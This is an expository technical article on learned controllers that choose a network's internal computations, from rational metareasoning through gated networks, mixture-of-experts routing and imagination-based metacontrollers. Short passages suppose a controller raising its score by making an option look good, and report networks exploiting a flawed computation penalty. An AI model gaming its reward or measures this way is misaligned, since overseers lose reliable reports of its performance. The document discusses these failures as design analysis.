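# Learned controllers that choose a network's internal computations

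## Choosing computations as a decision problem, 1988 to 2012

A computation controller is the part of an artificial system that chooses which internal computation to run next and when to stop. It learns this through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out choices, receives a numerical score and shifts towards the choices that scored well. A game-playing program may use a controller to pick which lines of play to examine. Some neural networks use one to skip layers on easy inputs, and since 2025 engineers have trained language models to decide whether a question needs extended reasoning.

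The theory of how to choose computations well is older than these systems. A fairly small group of researchers developed it between 1988 and 2012, mostly without using learning. They weighed the benefit of a computation against the resources it would use, and found that the ideal choice is easy to define but usually very hard to calculate.

### Internal and external actions

A robot that opens a door performs an external action. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) distinguishes these from internal actions, such as writing data to a memory location, and calls an internal action a "computation" if it may help an agent choose better external ones. Simulating a line of chess and running one more layer of a network are both computations in this sense. Every computation takes time and energy that the agent might otherwise use to act.

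A system with limited time has to choose which computations to run, and the choice can be difficult even when it can forecast exactly what each one will yield. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a newspaper company that must plan delivery routes in three cities before 5 a.m. It has a default plan for each city and an algorithm that can find savings if given more time. With five hours to spend, the company does best by giving three hours to one city and two to another, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, the best allocation changes completely, and the company should spend all six on the third city, which saves 4 units.

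*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes the object-level problem of choosing an action in the world from the metalevel problem of choosing what to compute beforehand. Classical game programs barely faced the metalevel problem because they explored moves in a fixed order to a fixed depth. This wasted effort on lines of play that were hopeless or whose outcome was already predictable.

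### What a computation is worth

Hay and colleagues trace the decision-theoretic treatment to 1968, when James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed selecting computations by how much they were expected to improve the final decision. Good had chess in mind. The idea returned in the 1980s as rational metareasoning, which means reasoning about which reasoning to do.

*Reasoning Under Varying and Uncertain Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1988) uses decision theory to optimise the value of computation when a machine does not know how much time it will have. It stresses that the partial result of an approximation method has several attributes, so a single measure of quality may not be enough to decide whether to continue. The entry for that paper in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* lists the situations it analyses: urgency, a deadline, and an uncertain deadline.

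Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the theory its general form in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and in a book of the same year, *Do the Right Thing*. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, sets out the book's formulas. Let $x$ be the option that looks best now, and $x_S$ the option that will look best after a computation $S$. In slightly simplified notation, the value of the computation is

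$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(x_S) - U(x)\big] - TC(|S|),$$

where $U$ is the worth of an option, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value, and $TC(|S|)$ is the cost of the time that $S$ takes. The ideal procedure follows at once. Run the computation with the highest value, repeat until none has a positive value, then take the option that looks best. A computation can fail this test because it costs too much, or because no result it could return would change the choice. (Many later systems replace the time cost with a flat charge for each step, the computation cost $\tau$.)

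The value of a computation is hard to calculate exactly because most computations are partial. The system runs one, checks the result and then runs another. The value of the first depends on what the system will do with the later ones, so an exact calculation has to include a forecast of the system's future computations. Russell and Wefald avoided this forecast with the single-step assumption, under which a program evaluates each computation as if it were the last before acting.

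In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald derived MGSS\*, an algorithm that picks search steps in order of estimated value, and applied it to the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, while examining significantly fewer positions, with both programs using the same evaluation function. The paper also showed that the assumption behind the algorithm does not hold in general.

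### Two hidden bits

A small example shows why. A system must choose between option A, worth 0.5 for certain, and option B, worth 1 if two hidden bits match and 0 if they differ. Each bit is set by a fair coin flip. Before choosing, the system may reveal either bit, which subtracts 0.05 from the value it receives.

Before the system opens either bit, B has an expected worth of 0.5, the same as A. After it opens one bit, the other is still a coin flip, so B is still worth 0.5 on average whether the first bit was 0 or 1. The first look therefore cannot change the decision. Under the single-step assumption, its value is −0.05, which is just the penalty for looking, so a controller that looks only one step ahead stops at once with 0.5.

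A controller that plans for both looks finds matching bits half the time, and the system then takes B for 1. Otherwise it takes A for 0.5. The expected result is 0.75, or 0.65 after subtracting 0.05 for each bit, which is 0.15 more than stopping. The one-step controller stops before opening the first bit, although it would open the second if the first were already open, because that raises the expected result from 0.5 to 0.75, a net gain of 0.20 after the 0.05 deduction.

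The single-step assumption fails here because evidence often matters only in combination, and a rule that evaluates each piece separately will reject the first. *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this error by defining a computation's value as the improvement from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole optimal sequence. By that definition, the first bit is worth 0.15.

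### The meta-level decision process

Defining "continuing optimally" requires a framework that assigns a value to a whole sequence of computations, and Hay and colleagues supplied one. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after an action, and a numerical reward for each move. An episode is one run through the process, from the initial state to the end. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

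In the meta-level decision process the actions are computations, and nothing in the outside world moves until the end. Its parts are these:

- A state is the list of results that the system has computed so far. The initial state is the empty list, and there is one terminal state.
- The actions are the computations still available, plus the action of stopping, which has the symbol $\bot$.
- A transition adds one result to the list. Its probability is the probability of that result given everything already on the list.
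- Each computation earns a reward of $-\tau$. Stopping earns the expected worth of whichever option looks best at that point.

The value of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is then

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - \tau N\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of computations the system performs before it stops, $S_N$ is the state in which it stops, and $\mu_i$ is the expected worth of option $i$ given the results so far. In the two-bit problem, the policy "open both" has the value 0.75 − 0.10.

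A good policy usually has to choose its next step based on earlier results. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites, for gold, silver or copper, or not dig at all, and that has five units of time for tests. It should test for silver first and let the result determine the next test, because a fixed order of tests does worse. If it finds silver, it should spend its remaining time testing for gold, since gold would be worth more than the silver and copper could not be. If it doesn't find silver, it should test for copper.

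Hay and colleagues proved that, in such processes, the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the two bits, perfect information would raise the expected result by 0.25, so at $\tau = 0.05$ the bound is five looks (the optimal policy makes two). They also proved that individual runs can exceed this bound. When a system uses noisy simulations to tell a slightly good option from a slightly bad one, the evidence can keep returning to an even balance, and the optimal policy then goes on sampling. Arbitrarily long runs have a positive probability, though it shrinks exponentially with their length.

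They also proved that whenever the one-step policy, which they call "myopic," performs a computation, the optimal policy would compute there too. The myopic policy may therefore stop too early but never too late.

Hay and colleagues also showed that a controller cannot always choose the best computation by giving each one a score that depends only on the option it concerns and running the one with the highest score. Their counterexample has one risky option, one safer option with a higher average value, and a third option whose value is already known. The system should inspect the risky option first if the known value is low, but the safer one first if the known value is middling, even though the risky and safer options are the same in both cases. A controller therefore needs to consider the whole state of the computation, including the options it is not currently examining.

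The same paper criticizes UCT, the rule that the programs then winning at Go used to pick the next move sequence to simulate. UCT treats each simulation as a pull on a slot machine, but a gambler loses money by pulling a bad machine, whereas simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. UCT therefore too rarely examines moves that currently look weak. It also has no rule for when to stop. Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control* treats how long to think before acting as half of the problem, along with which computations will best inform a decision.

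Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations provided they all concern a single option. It solves the two-bit problem because both bits concern B. In tests with 25 options of unknown quality, it lost significantly less than every other policy tested over a wide range of computation penalties. The myopic policy stalled because it soon reached a point where no single further simulation could change the choice.

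For Go, the researchers had no prior probabilities to work from, so they used upper bounds on the value of information. They modified an existing program, Pachi, to choose simulations by these bounds at the current position and kept UCT for choosing them deeper in the tree. On a 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against plain UCT. This was a real gain, but they had set the stopping threshold using calibration games, and they said they had nothing better than UCT for positions deeper in the tree.

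### Why solve it by learning

Given a complete probability model, one can in principle solve a meta-level decision process by working backwards from every possible final state, and sometimes this is practical. Hay and colleagues showed that for a choice between one option of known value and one with an unknown success rate, the optimal policy needs at most $1/(4\tau) - 3$ simulations, which is 247 when $\tau = 0.001$. They also showed that the time to compute this policy grows only with the square of $1/\tau$.

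The number of states grows rapidly with the number of options. With 25 options and up to 100 simulations among them, there are more than $10^{40}$ possible tallies of successes and failures. The blinkered policy avoids this growth by treating each option separately, but this works only where each computation bears on one option and the options are independent of each other.

In 2003 Conitzer and Sandholm showed that several versions of the problem of choosing computations are inherently hard. The newspaper company's problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows moderately with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Choosing which option to evaluate first is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult, even when each option needs at most one test and can only turn out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. When the system must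 pick a limited number of tests to work out what state the world is in, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists think is harder still. These results concern worst cases, and Conitzer and Sandholm point out that the newspaper problem becomes easy if every extra hour brings less benefit than the hour before. Still, a controller defeats its purpose if it takes longer to choose computations than they would take to run.

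The theory is also hard to apply to neural networks because it assumes that someone can specify how likely each result of a computation is. Nobody has these probabilities for the layers of a trained network or for the errors of a learned simulator. A controller that learns from experience doesn't need them, because it can run computations and adjust its choices according to how the final decision turned out. Most of the work happens once, during training, and each choice afterwards takes one quick pass through a network.

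Many of the later controllers learn by the policy gradient. It requires a policy that chooses at random, with probabilities that training can shift, and a meta-level policy can have that form: *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines one version that names a single computation for each state and another that gives a probability to each. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability of choice $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The controller samples choices $a_1, \dots, a_T$ over an episode and receives a total reward $R$ at the end. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the update rule, which he named REINFORCE. In present-day notation it is

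$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the sampled choice more likely. The baseline $b$ can be a running average of past rewards, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If an episode's reward is above the baseline, the update makes all of its choices more likely, and if it is below, less likely. Williams proved for the basic one-step case that the average of these updates never points towards lower expected reward. The rule doesn't require knowing how choices lead to rewards, but its updates are noisy because every choice in an episode is judged by the same final reward.

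To apply this to the two bits, suppose a controller opens the first bit with probability one half, always opens the second after the first, and has a baseline of 0.5. One weight sets the first probability through a logistic curve. Stopping at once returns 0.5, which equals the baseline, so the weight does not change. Opening both bits returns 0.9 when they match and 0.4 when they differ, which changes the weight by $+0.2\eta$ or $-0.05\eta$ respectively. These two cases are equally common, so over many episodes the controller tends to open the bits more often.

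$R$ covers everything up to the stop, so the rule does not depend on the single-step assumption. An untrained controller can still fail in the same way. If it opens the second bit less than a quarter of the time after opening the first, opening the first returns less than 0.5 on average, and the updates make the controller open it less often. Training corrects this only if the controller still opens the first bit often enough to learn that the second is worth opening.

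In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a neural design that had some of the necessary parts. It paired two recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back in as input, and so carry a memory), a controller and a world model. The world model learned to predict the results of the controller's actions, and the controller used it to plan several steps ahead, picking the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, used one network to propose a plan, then improved the plan by gradient descent through a chain of learned world models. They tested this method on a robotics task and on balancing a pole. Both designs planned by a fixed procedure, with no component that learned whether another query to the model was worth the extra computation. The metacontroller experiments of 2017 added such a component.

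### The scope of a controller

Controllers differ widely in how much they control. Five questions determine a controller's scope, and the farsighted controller in the two-bit problem has about the smallest scope that is still interesting.

| Question | Answer for the two-bit problem |
|---|---|
| What does the controller observe? | The bits it has opened so far |
| What can it choose? | To open another bit or to stop |
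| What is it rewarded for? | The worth of the final option, minus 0.05 per bit |
| Over what horizon? | One decision, after at most two looks |
| How do its choices reach the world? | Only by changing which option looks better when it stops |

Small engineering changes can alter the decision problem. In the Go experiment, unused simulations carried over to the next move, so saving effort on one move had value later in the game. Hay and colleagues approximated that value with a fixed penalty for computation and kept the horizon at one move. A controller that learned from the game's final result would have the whole game as its horizon.

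In the meta-level decision process, the reward for stopping is the *expected* value of the option that looks best, which is harmless while the probabilities are correct. If a learned estimate replaces those probabilities, a controller could raise its score by choosing computations that make an option look good, whether or not it is.

Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether a trained controller amounts to a learned agent with its own objective inside the larger system. The question is most pressing when the larger system is meant only to estimate probabilities or answer questions, and its builders did not set out to make an agent.

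## Switching parts of a network on and off, 2013 to 2018

Most neural networks do the same arithmetic for every input. Conditional computation means running only the parts of a network that a particular input needs. *Exponentially Increasing the Capacity-to-Computation Ratio for Conditional Computation in Deep Learning* (2014) credits Yoshua Bengio and colleagues with proposing it for deep learning in 2013. The aim was to match the efficiency of decision trees, which can contain thousands of tests but still run quickly because each input goes through only the tests along one branch.

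A network that runs only some of its parts needs gates to select them, and these gates are hard to train. Backpropagation, the usual training method, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the network's error. A tiny change in weights almost never flips a gate that is either on or off, so the calculated effect is zero and the gate learns nothing. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Yoshua Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) examined several remedies. One is to let the gate switch at random and train it with a special case of REINFORCE, the policy-gradient rule. Another, the straight-through estimator, copies the gradient from the gate's output back to its input as if the switch were absent. This is a heuristic, and the copied gradient is not guaranteed to point in the right direction.

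### A policy for every layer

Emmanuel Bengio, Bacon and colleagues (2015), in *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models*, trained their gates by policy gradient. They divided each hidden layer into blocks of units and gave each layer its own small controller. For one input, the system works like this:

1. The controller reads $s$, the activations of the layer below.
2. It computes a probability for each block, $\sigma = \mathrm{sigmoid}(Zs + d)$, where $Z$ and $d$ are its weights.
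3. It draws a 0 or a 1 for each block at random, using those probabilities.
4. The network computes the blocks that drew a 1 and sets the output of the others to zero.
5. The next layer's controller reads the result and does the same. The final layer, which names the class, always runs in full.

The REINFORCE updates use only the prediction error, $C = -\log P(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct label for input $x$. Nothing in that signal favours running fewer blocks, so the researchers added three penalties. Let $\sigma_{ij}$ be the probability that block $j$ runs on example $i$, and let $r$ be a target share of blocks, such as one in sixteen. Then

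$$L_b = \sum_j \Big|\operatorname{mean}_i \sigma_{ij} - r\Big|, \qquad L_e = \operatorname{mean}_i \Big|\operatorname{mean}_j \sigma_{ij} - r\Big|, \qquad L_v = -\sum_j \operatorname{Var}_i(\sigma_{ij}).$$

The term $L_b$ pushes each block to run on about a fraction $r$ of the examples, and $L_e$ pushes each example to use about a fraction $r$ of the blocks. A controller could satisfy both by giving every block probability $r$ regardless of the input. $L_v$ discourages this by favouring blocks whose probability varies from one example to the next. All three terms are smooth functions of the weights, so backpropagation can compute their gradients.

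The cost of computation therefore enters training through a quota, not through the reward. Because $L_e$ applies the same quota to every example, the controller mostly learns which blocks to run, not how many. Without the penalties, the controllers either used more and more units or shut some off very early in training. Even with them, REINFORCE pushed the probabilities up, and the best model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ran 18% of its blocks on average against a target of 6.25%.

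That model got 49.7% of the test photographs wrong and took 2.0 seconds to process them all on a single processor core. An ordinary network with the same error rate took 8.34 seconds. The gated network's speed depended on special code for skipping blocks. With standard code it took 10.4 seconds, longer than the ordinary network. Networks that dropped blocks at random, instead of learning which to drop, had error rates of 59% or more. On photographs of house numbers, the best gated network had an error rate of 7.3% and took 10.2 seconds, compared with 9.1% and 16.8 seconds for the best ordinary network. On handwritten digits, the networks were too small for gating to save any time.

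Training took 1.5 to 3 times longer than usual. The baselines were also weak because they were fully connected networks, which do poorly on photographs. By comparison, the residual networks in the 2017 experiments have an error rate of about 7% on CIFAR-10.

### Halting without a reward

A controller that decides only how long to compute can avoid random choices. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) lets a recurrent network process the same input several times before producing an output. After each step $n$, a halting unit emits a number $h_n$ between 0 and 1, and the network stops at the first step where the sum of these numbers reaches 0.99. The output is a weighted average of the outputs at all the steps. Each step before the last has weight $h_n$, and the last step gets the remainder, so that the weights add up to one.

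If the halting unit emits 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, for instance, the network stops after three steps with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The training loss is

$$\hat{L} = L + \tau\,(N + R),$$

summed over the inputs in a sequence, where $L$ is the prediction error and $\tau$ is the computation cost. Here the penalty is $3.2\tau$. Training treats $N$ as a constant and reduces $R$, which makes the network reach the threshold sooner.

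Graves considered sampling the decision to halt but decided against it. Each halting decision affects all the later ones, so he expected the noise from sampling to build up over a long sequence, as other researchers had seen with policy gradients. He instead took a weighted average of the outputs from several steps, which removes the noise but requires the average to be a sensible output itself. He argued that this tends to hold in neural networks, and that training usually concentrates the weight on one step.

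The resulting gradient has a familiar form. Leaving out a matching term for the network's internal state, for any step before the last it is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{L}}{\partial h_n} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,(y_n - y_N) - \tau,$$

where $y_n$ is the output at step $n$ and $y$ is the averaged output. Raising $h_n$ moves weight from the final result to an earlier one. Training does this whenever the estimated increase in error is less than $\tau$, which amounts to a local test of whether the later computation was worth its cost. The test covers only steps that the network actually ran. For the last step the gradient is zero, so a network that stops after one step gets no signal that a second would have helped. A controller that samples its choices would occasionally try the second step and find out.

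In a parity test, the network had to tell whether a list of up to 64 digits contained an odd number of ones. Without adaptive time it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive time and $\tau$ at 0.03 or below, the error fell below 5%. On sorting numbers, the error fell from about 12% to about 6%, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation. Adaptive time did little to improve accuracy at predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. The network spent extra steps at spaces, commas and full stops, but not on random ID numbers, which are hard to predict but where more computation could not have helped.

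Graves found the behaviour quite sensitive to $\tau$ and had no good way to choose it. He also reported a failure with a different version of the penalty, based on the *expected* number of steps under the halting probabilities. The networks put almost all the probability on the first step, which kept the penalty small, but went on computing for many more steps and produced final values so large that they dominated the average anyway. The networks had no reward-trained policy, so a learned system can exploit a bad measure of its computation without reinforcement learning. *PonderNet* (2021) later revised the halting rule and averaged the loss, rather than the outputs, over steps.

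Averaging suits halting because the network has to run the earlier steps anyway. When the choice is between blocks, averaging requires running all of them, so it saves no computation during training.

### Three controllers from November 2017

Three papers from the same month went back to reinforcement learning. *BlockDrop* (Wu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2017) and *SkipNet* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) both used residual networks, which are long stacks of blocks. Each block adds its result to its own input, so the network can skip a block and pass the input on unchanged. *Routing Networks* (Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer, 2017) instead aimed to let one network learn many tasks without them interfering with each other.

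| System | What the policy sees | When it decides | How cost enters the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockDrop, Wu and colleagues | The image | Once, for all blocks, before the main network runs | A correct answer earns more if it used fewer blocks |
| SkipNet, Wang and colleagues | The output of the previous layer, plus a memory of earlier gates | Layer by layer | Each skipped layer earns a fixed bonus |
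| Routing Networks, Rosenbaum and colleagues | In the best version, only the task label and the depth | Layer by layer | Hardly at all: an optional bonus for reusing blocks worked best at or near zero |

In BlockDrop, a small policy network gives each of the $K$ blocks a probability of running. If the main network then runs $k$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - (k/K)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ -\gamma & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

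where a larger $\gamma$ favours accuracy over speed. Dropping the first half of the blocks raises the reward for a correct answer from 0 to 0.75, and dropping the rest could add only 0.25. Starting from a random policy did not work, because 54 blocks allow $2^{54}$ combinations. The researchers therefore let the policy control only the last block at first, then the last two, and so on. Finally they trained the policy and the main network together.

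On CIFAR-10, the finished system reached 93.6% accuracy using an average of 16.9 of the 54 blocks, compared with 93.2% for the full network. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the system matched the full network's 76.4% accuracy with 20% less arithmetic. It tended to use fewer blocks for images with one clear object in the centre.

Before joint training, the result depended almost entirely on the controller. Its policy reached 75.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 20 blocks, while fixed or random selections of similar size stayed below 15%. After joint training, a fixed selection of 17 evenly spread blocks reached 92.7%, less than a percentage point behind the learned policy. Most of the saving on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from the network being deeper than necessary. The learned policy had a clearer lead on the harder CIFAR-100, with 73.7% against 69.9%.

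Wu and colleagues also built a version that decided block by block, using the results so far. This version had more information to decide with, but it was slower than the full network because the controller itself takes time to run. The full network took 24.1 milliseconds per image, the block-by-block version took 29.1, and the version that decided once took 10.9.

SkipNet does decide layer by layer, and its researchers kept the gates cheap. Their best design, a tiny recurrent network shared by all the layers, needs about 0.04% of the arithmetic of one block. Training minimises

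$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1 - g_i)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $g_i$ is 1 if layer $i$ runs and 0 if not, $N$ is the number of gated layers, and $\alpha$ sets the value of skipping. The weights get an ordinary gradient from $L$ and a REINFORCE gradient for the gates.

When reinforcement learning alone trained the whole network from scratch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Wang and colleagues instead first trained the network with hard gates in the forward pass and smooth ones during backpropagation, much like the straight-through estimator of 2013. They then refined the gates with REINFORCE, which cut computation by a further 10% or more. The final networks kept their accuracy to within half a percentage point and saved 50% of the arithmetic on CIFAR-10, 37% on CIFAR-100, 86% on house numbers and 30%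 on ImageNet. These figures count operations rather than time, and fewer operations may not make a network faster, as the slow block-by-block version of BlockDrop showed.

A 38-layer SkipNet trained with smooth gates throughout and then switched to hard decisions scored 66.7%, against 90.8% when trained with hard gates from the start. Both SkipNet and BlockDrop also beat adaptive computation time, which *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) had applied to residual networks. This isn't much evidence that reinforcement learning works better than gradients, because SkipNet and BlockDrop can skip any block, while adaptive computation time can only stop early within a group of blocks.

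In Routing Networks, the router picks one of several blocks at each depth and receives a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The best version had a separate learner for each task and stored its choices in a small table, so the routing probabilities were the same for every image from a task. With CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, it reached 60% accuracy, compared with 53% for cross-stitch networks, which blend the outputs of all the blocks. It also trained in 5.6 hours instead of about 38, because each example passed through only the chosen blocks. A single learner for all the tasks reached 44%. It often sent every task through the same one or two blocks, probably because it began favouring them before it had tried the others enough.

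### Routing in current language models

Large networks adopted conditional computation, mostly without reinforcement learning. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, describes top-$k$ routing as the basis of current designs. A layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) explains that a router scores each expert for the current token (a word or piece of a word), turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and runs only the $k$ experts with the highest weights. The layer's output is the weighted sum of those experts' results.

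The choice of the top $k$ is still a hard switch, but the router's weights multiply the results of the chosen sub-networks, so backpropagation can reach the router through those weights, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Some designs add random noise to the scores during training so that less popular sub-networks are sometimes chosen. This partly addresses an objection that Rosenbaum and colleagues raised in 2017, that such routers only approximate a hard choice and do not model the trade-off between exploring and using what already works. Most designs also need a separate penalty or adjustment to spread the work evenly, for the same reason that Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues needed $L_b$.

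Kimi K2, one of Li's examples, has 384 of these sub-networks in a layer and runs eight for each token, using about 33 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters. Since $k$ is fixed, an easy token gets as much computation as a hard one, and the router chooses only which sub-networks run. Reinforcement learning still has a small role in this research. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) tried it again for training routers in large language models. *Ada-K Routing* (2024) adds a small component that sets how many sub-networks each token uses and is trained with PPO, a later policy-gradient method.

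These gates have a horizon of a single input and affect the world only by changing the network's answer. Their training reward usually depends on the correct label, so making a wrong answer look convincing does not increase it. They also have no world model, because running a block produces new activations rather than a prediction of what an action would cause. A gate can therefore skip a layer or choose a different one, but it cannot choose which action to simulate or which simulator to rely on.

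## Deciding when, how long and with what to simulate, 2017

A system that can simulate an action before taking it has to choose how many simulations to run and which simulator to use, two choices that a gated network does not face. Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, trained a computation controller to make both choices.

The system handles one-shot problems, in which it receives a scene and a goal and takes a single action. The task loss measures how far the result is from the goal, and the reward is the negative of this loss.

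### The metacontroller's loop

The whole agent, which they call the metacontroller, has four kinds of part:

- The action proposer is a network that suggests an action.
- Each expert predicts what would follow from a suggested action. Experts differ in accuracy and in price.
- The memory is a recurrent network that condenses all the suggestions and predictions so far into a list of numbers, the history.
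- The computation controller chooses between consulting an expert and acting.

Hamrick and colleagues call the computation controller the "manager" and the action proposer the "controller", which can confuse anyone who reads the original. The loop runs like this:

1. The proposer reads the scene, the goal and the history, and suggests an action.
2. The computation controller reads the same three things and picks a number. Zero means "execute", and any other number $k$ means "consult expert $k$".
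3. If the controller picked an expert, that expert predicts the outcome of the suggested action. The memory adds the action, the expert's identity and the prediction to the history, and the loop returns to the first step.
4. If the controller picked zero, the agent carries out the suggested action in the world.

The controller doesn't see the current suggestion when it makes its choice. When it stops, the agent therefore executes a new suggestion that no expert has checked, and relies on the proposer having learned enough from the earlier tests. Because the executed action can differ from every action tested, the loop provides less assurance than Hamrick and colleagues suggest when they say that consulting experts lets an agent make sure an action is not disastrous before executing it.

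The controller's aim is to minimise the total loss

$$L_T = L_P + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \tau_{k_n},$$

where $L_P$ is the task loss, $N$ is the number of consultations, $k_n$ is the expert consulted at step $n$, and $\tau_k$ is the price of expert $k$.

This is a meta-level decision process in which the reward for stopping depends on the action's actual result, not its expected value. A computation that only makes a bad action look good therefore does not increase the controller's reward.

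### How each part learns

The computation controller's choices are discrete, like those of an on-off gate, so Hamrick and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, using the total loss.

The proposer and the memory learn from the task loss alone. Their training needs a gradient, which the real world doesn't provide, so it uses a critic, a differentiable model that estimates an action's task loss. The gradient passes from the critic's estimate for the final action back through the proposer, the memory and the experts' predictions to the earlier suggestions. An early suggestion therefore gets credit for how much testing it improved the final action, and the proposer can learn to suggest actions that are worth testing even if they would be poor ones to execute.

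The experts learn by supervised training. They predict the result of an action, then adjust their weights to bring the prediction closer to the actual result. The critic learns the same way. All the parts train at the same time, but with different learning rates.

Only the computation controller is penalized for computation. The proposer treats the controller's choices as given during training, so its own loss doesn't reward reaching a good action quickly. It is pushed to do so only indirectly, because the controller ends some episodes early.

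The proposer is trained to choose actions that the critic scores well, but a flawed critic can give a bad action a good score. The critic limits this risk by continuing to learn from the real results of the proposer's actions. The split spares the computation controller this problem, since the controller learns from the real loss.

### An episode at two prices

Suppose that for some scene the task loss would be 0.50 if the agent acted at once, and 0.20, 0.12 or 0.10 if it acted after one, two or three consultations. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The best time to stop depends on the price:

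| Consultations | Task loss | Total at τ = 0.05 | Total at τ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The three consultations cut the task loss by 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and each is worth running if its cut is larger than $\tau$. The agent should therefore stop after two consultations at the lower $\tau$, for a total of 0.22, and after one at the higher $\tau$, for a total of 0.35.

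That one-step comparison works here, unlike in the two-bit problem, because each consultation helps less than the one before.

The controller doesn't know the losses in this table, so it has to judge from the scene and the history how much another consultation is likely to help, which varies between scenes. Suppose a second, easier scene has task losses of 0.12, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.09. At $\tau = 0.05$ the agent should act at once, for a total of 0.12. If the agent has to consult the same number of times on both scenes, it does best with one consultation on each, for an average total of 0.20. Consulting twice on the hard scene and not at all on the easy one lowers the average to 0.17.

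### Five planets and one burst of the thrusters

Hamrick and colleagues tested the system on a simulated spaceship. The ship starts at rest among fixed planets whose gravity bends its path. It has enough fuel to fire its thrusters once, and it must reach its mothership exactly 11 time steps later. The action is the direction and strength of that burst. The researchers made five versions of the task, with one to five planets, and generated 100,000 training scenes and 1,000 test scenes for each.

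There were three experts. One was the true simulator, identical to the world. Another was an interaction network, a learned model that computes how objects affect each other and predicts the ship's whole path. The third was a plain network that predicts only where the ship ends up.

They first trained agents without a computation controller, each of which took a fixed number of consultations between zero and ten. With five planets, the lowest average task losses were:

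| Expert | Lowest task loss |
|---|---|
| None: the agent executes its first suggestion | 0.583 |
| Plain network | 0.375 |
| Interaction network | 0.117 |
| True simulator | 0.0683 |

The researchers draw the target as a bullseye, with a loss of 0.15 at the outer edge and 0.03 or less at the centre. Only the agents with the two better experts had an average loss small enough to fall on the target.

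Even the plain network helped, although it predicted badly. Part of that gain could come from size, because an agent with an expert and a memory has more weights than one without. Hamrick and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that agents also tended to perform better with two consultations than with one, even though these agents have the same parts.

The number of consultations that helped depended on the task. With one or two planets and either of the better experts, agents gained little after the second or third consultation. With four or five planets, they needed five to eight before their results levelled off. A fixed number would therefore waste computation on some scenes or be too low for others.

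The researchers then added the computation controller and trained a separate agent at each of 21 penalties for computation, from zero to 0.4. The median total loss was 11% below that of the best fixed-step agent with the interaction network, and 15% below with the true simulator. The comparison favored the fixed-step agents, because for each penalty the researchers chose, after the fact, the number of steps that gave the lowest total loss. The 15% figure is for an ideal case, though, because the true simulator also served as the critic and gave the proposer exact gradients. With the plain network as its only expert, the controller did very poorly and its results varied widely.

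The controllers also consulted more on harder scenes. Hamrick and colleagues measured difficulty by the loss of the agent that acts without consulting anything. The number of consultations rose with this loss at each of the per-consultation penalties they plotted. A controller that had only learned a good average number of consultations would not show this pattern.

But better allocation may not account for all of the 11% and 15%. The adaptive agents beat the best fixed-step agents even when computation carried little or no penalty, and so saving it gained little. The researchers' explanation is that a fixed-step agent that finds a good action early must remember it through the remaining steps and suggest it again at the end. They found that agents with many fixed steps trained less reliably, probably for this reason. Part of the advantage may therefore be that stopping early makes the proposer's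 task easier to learn.

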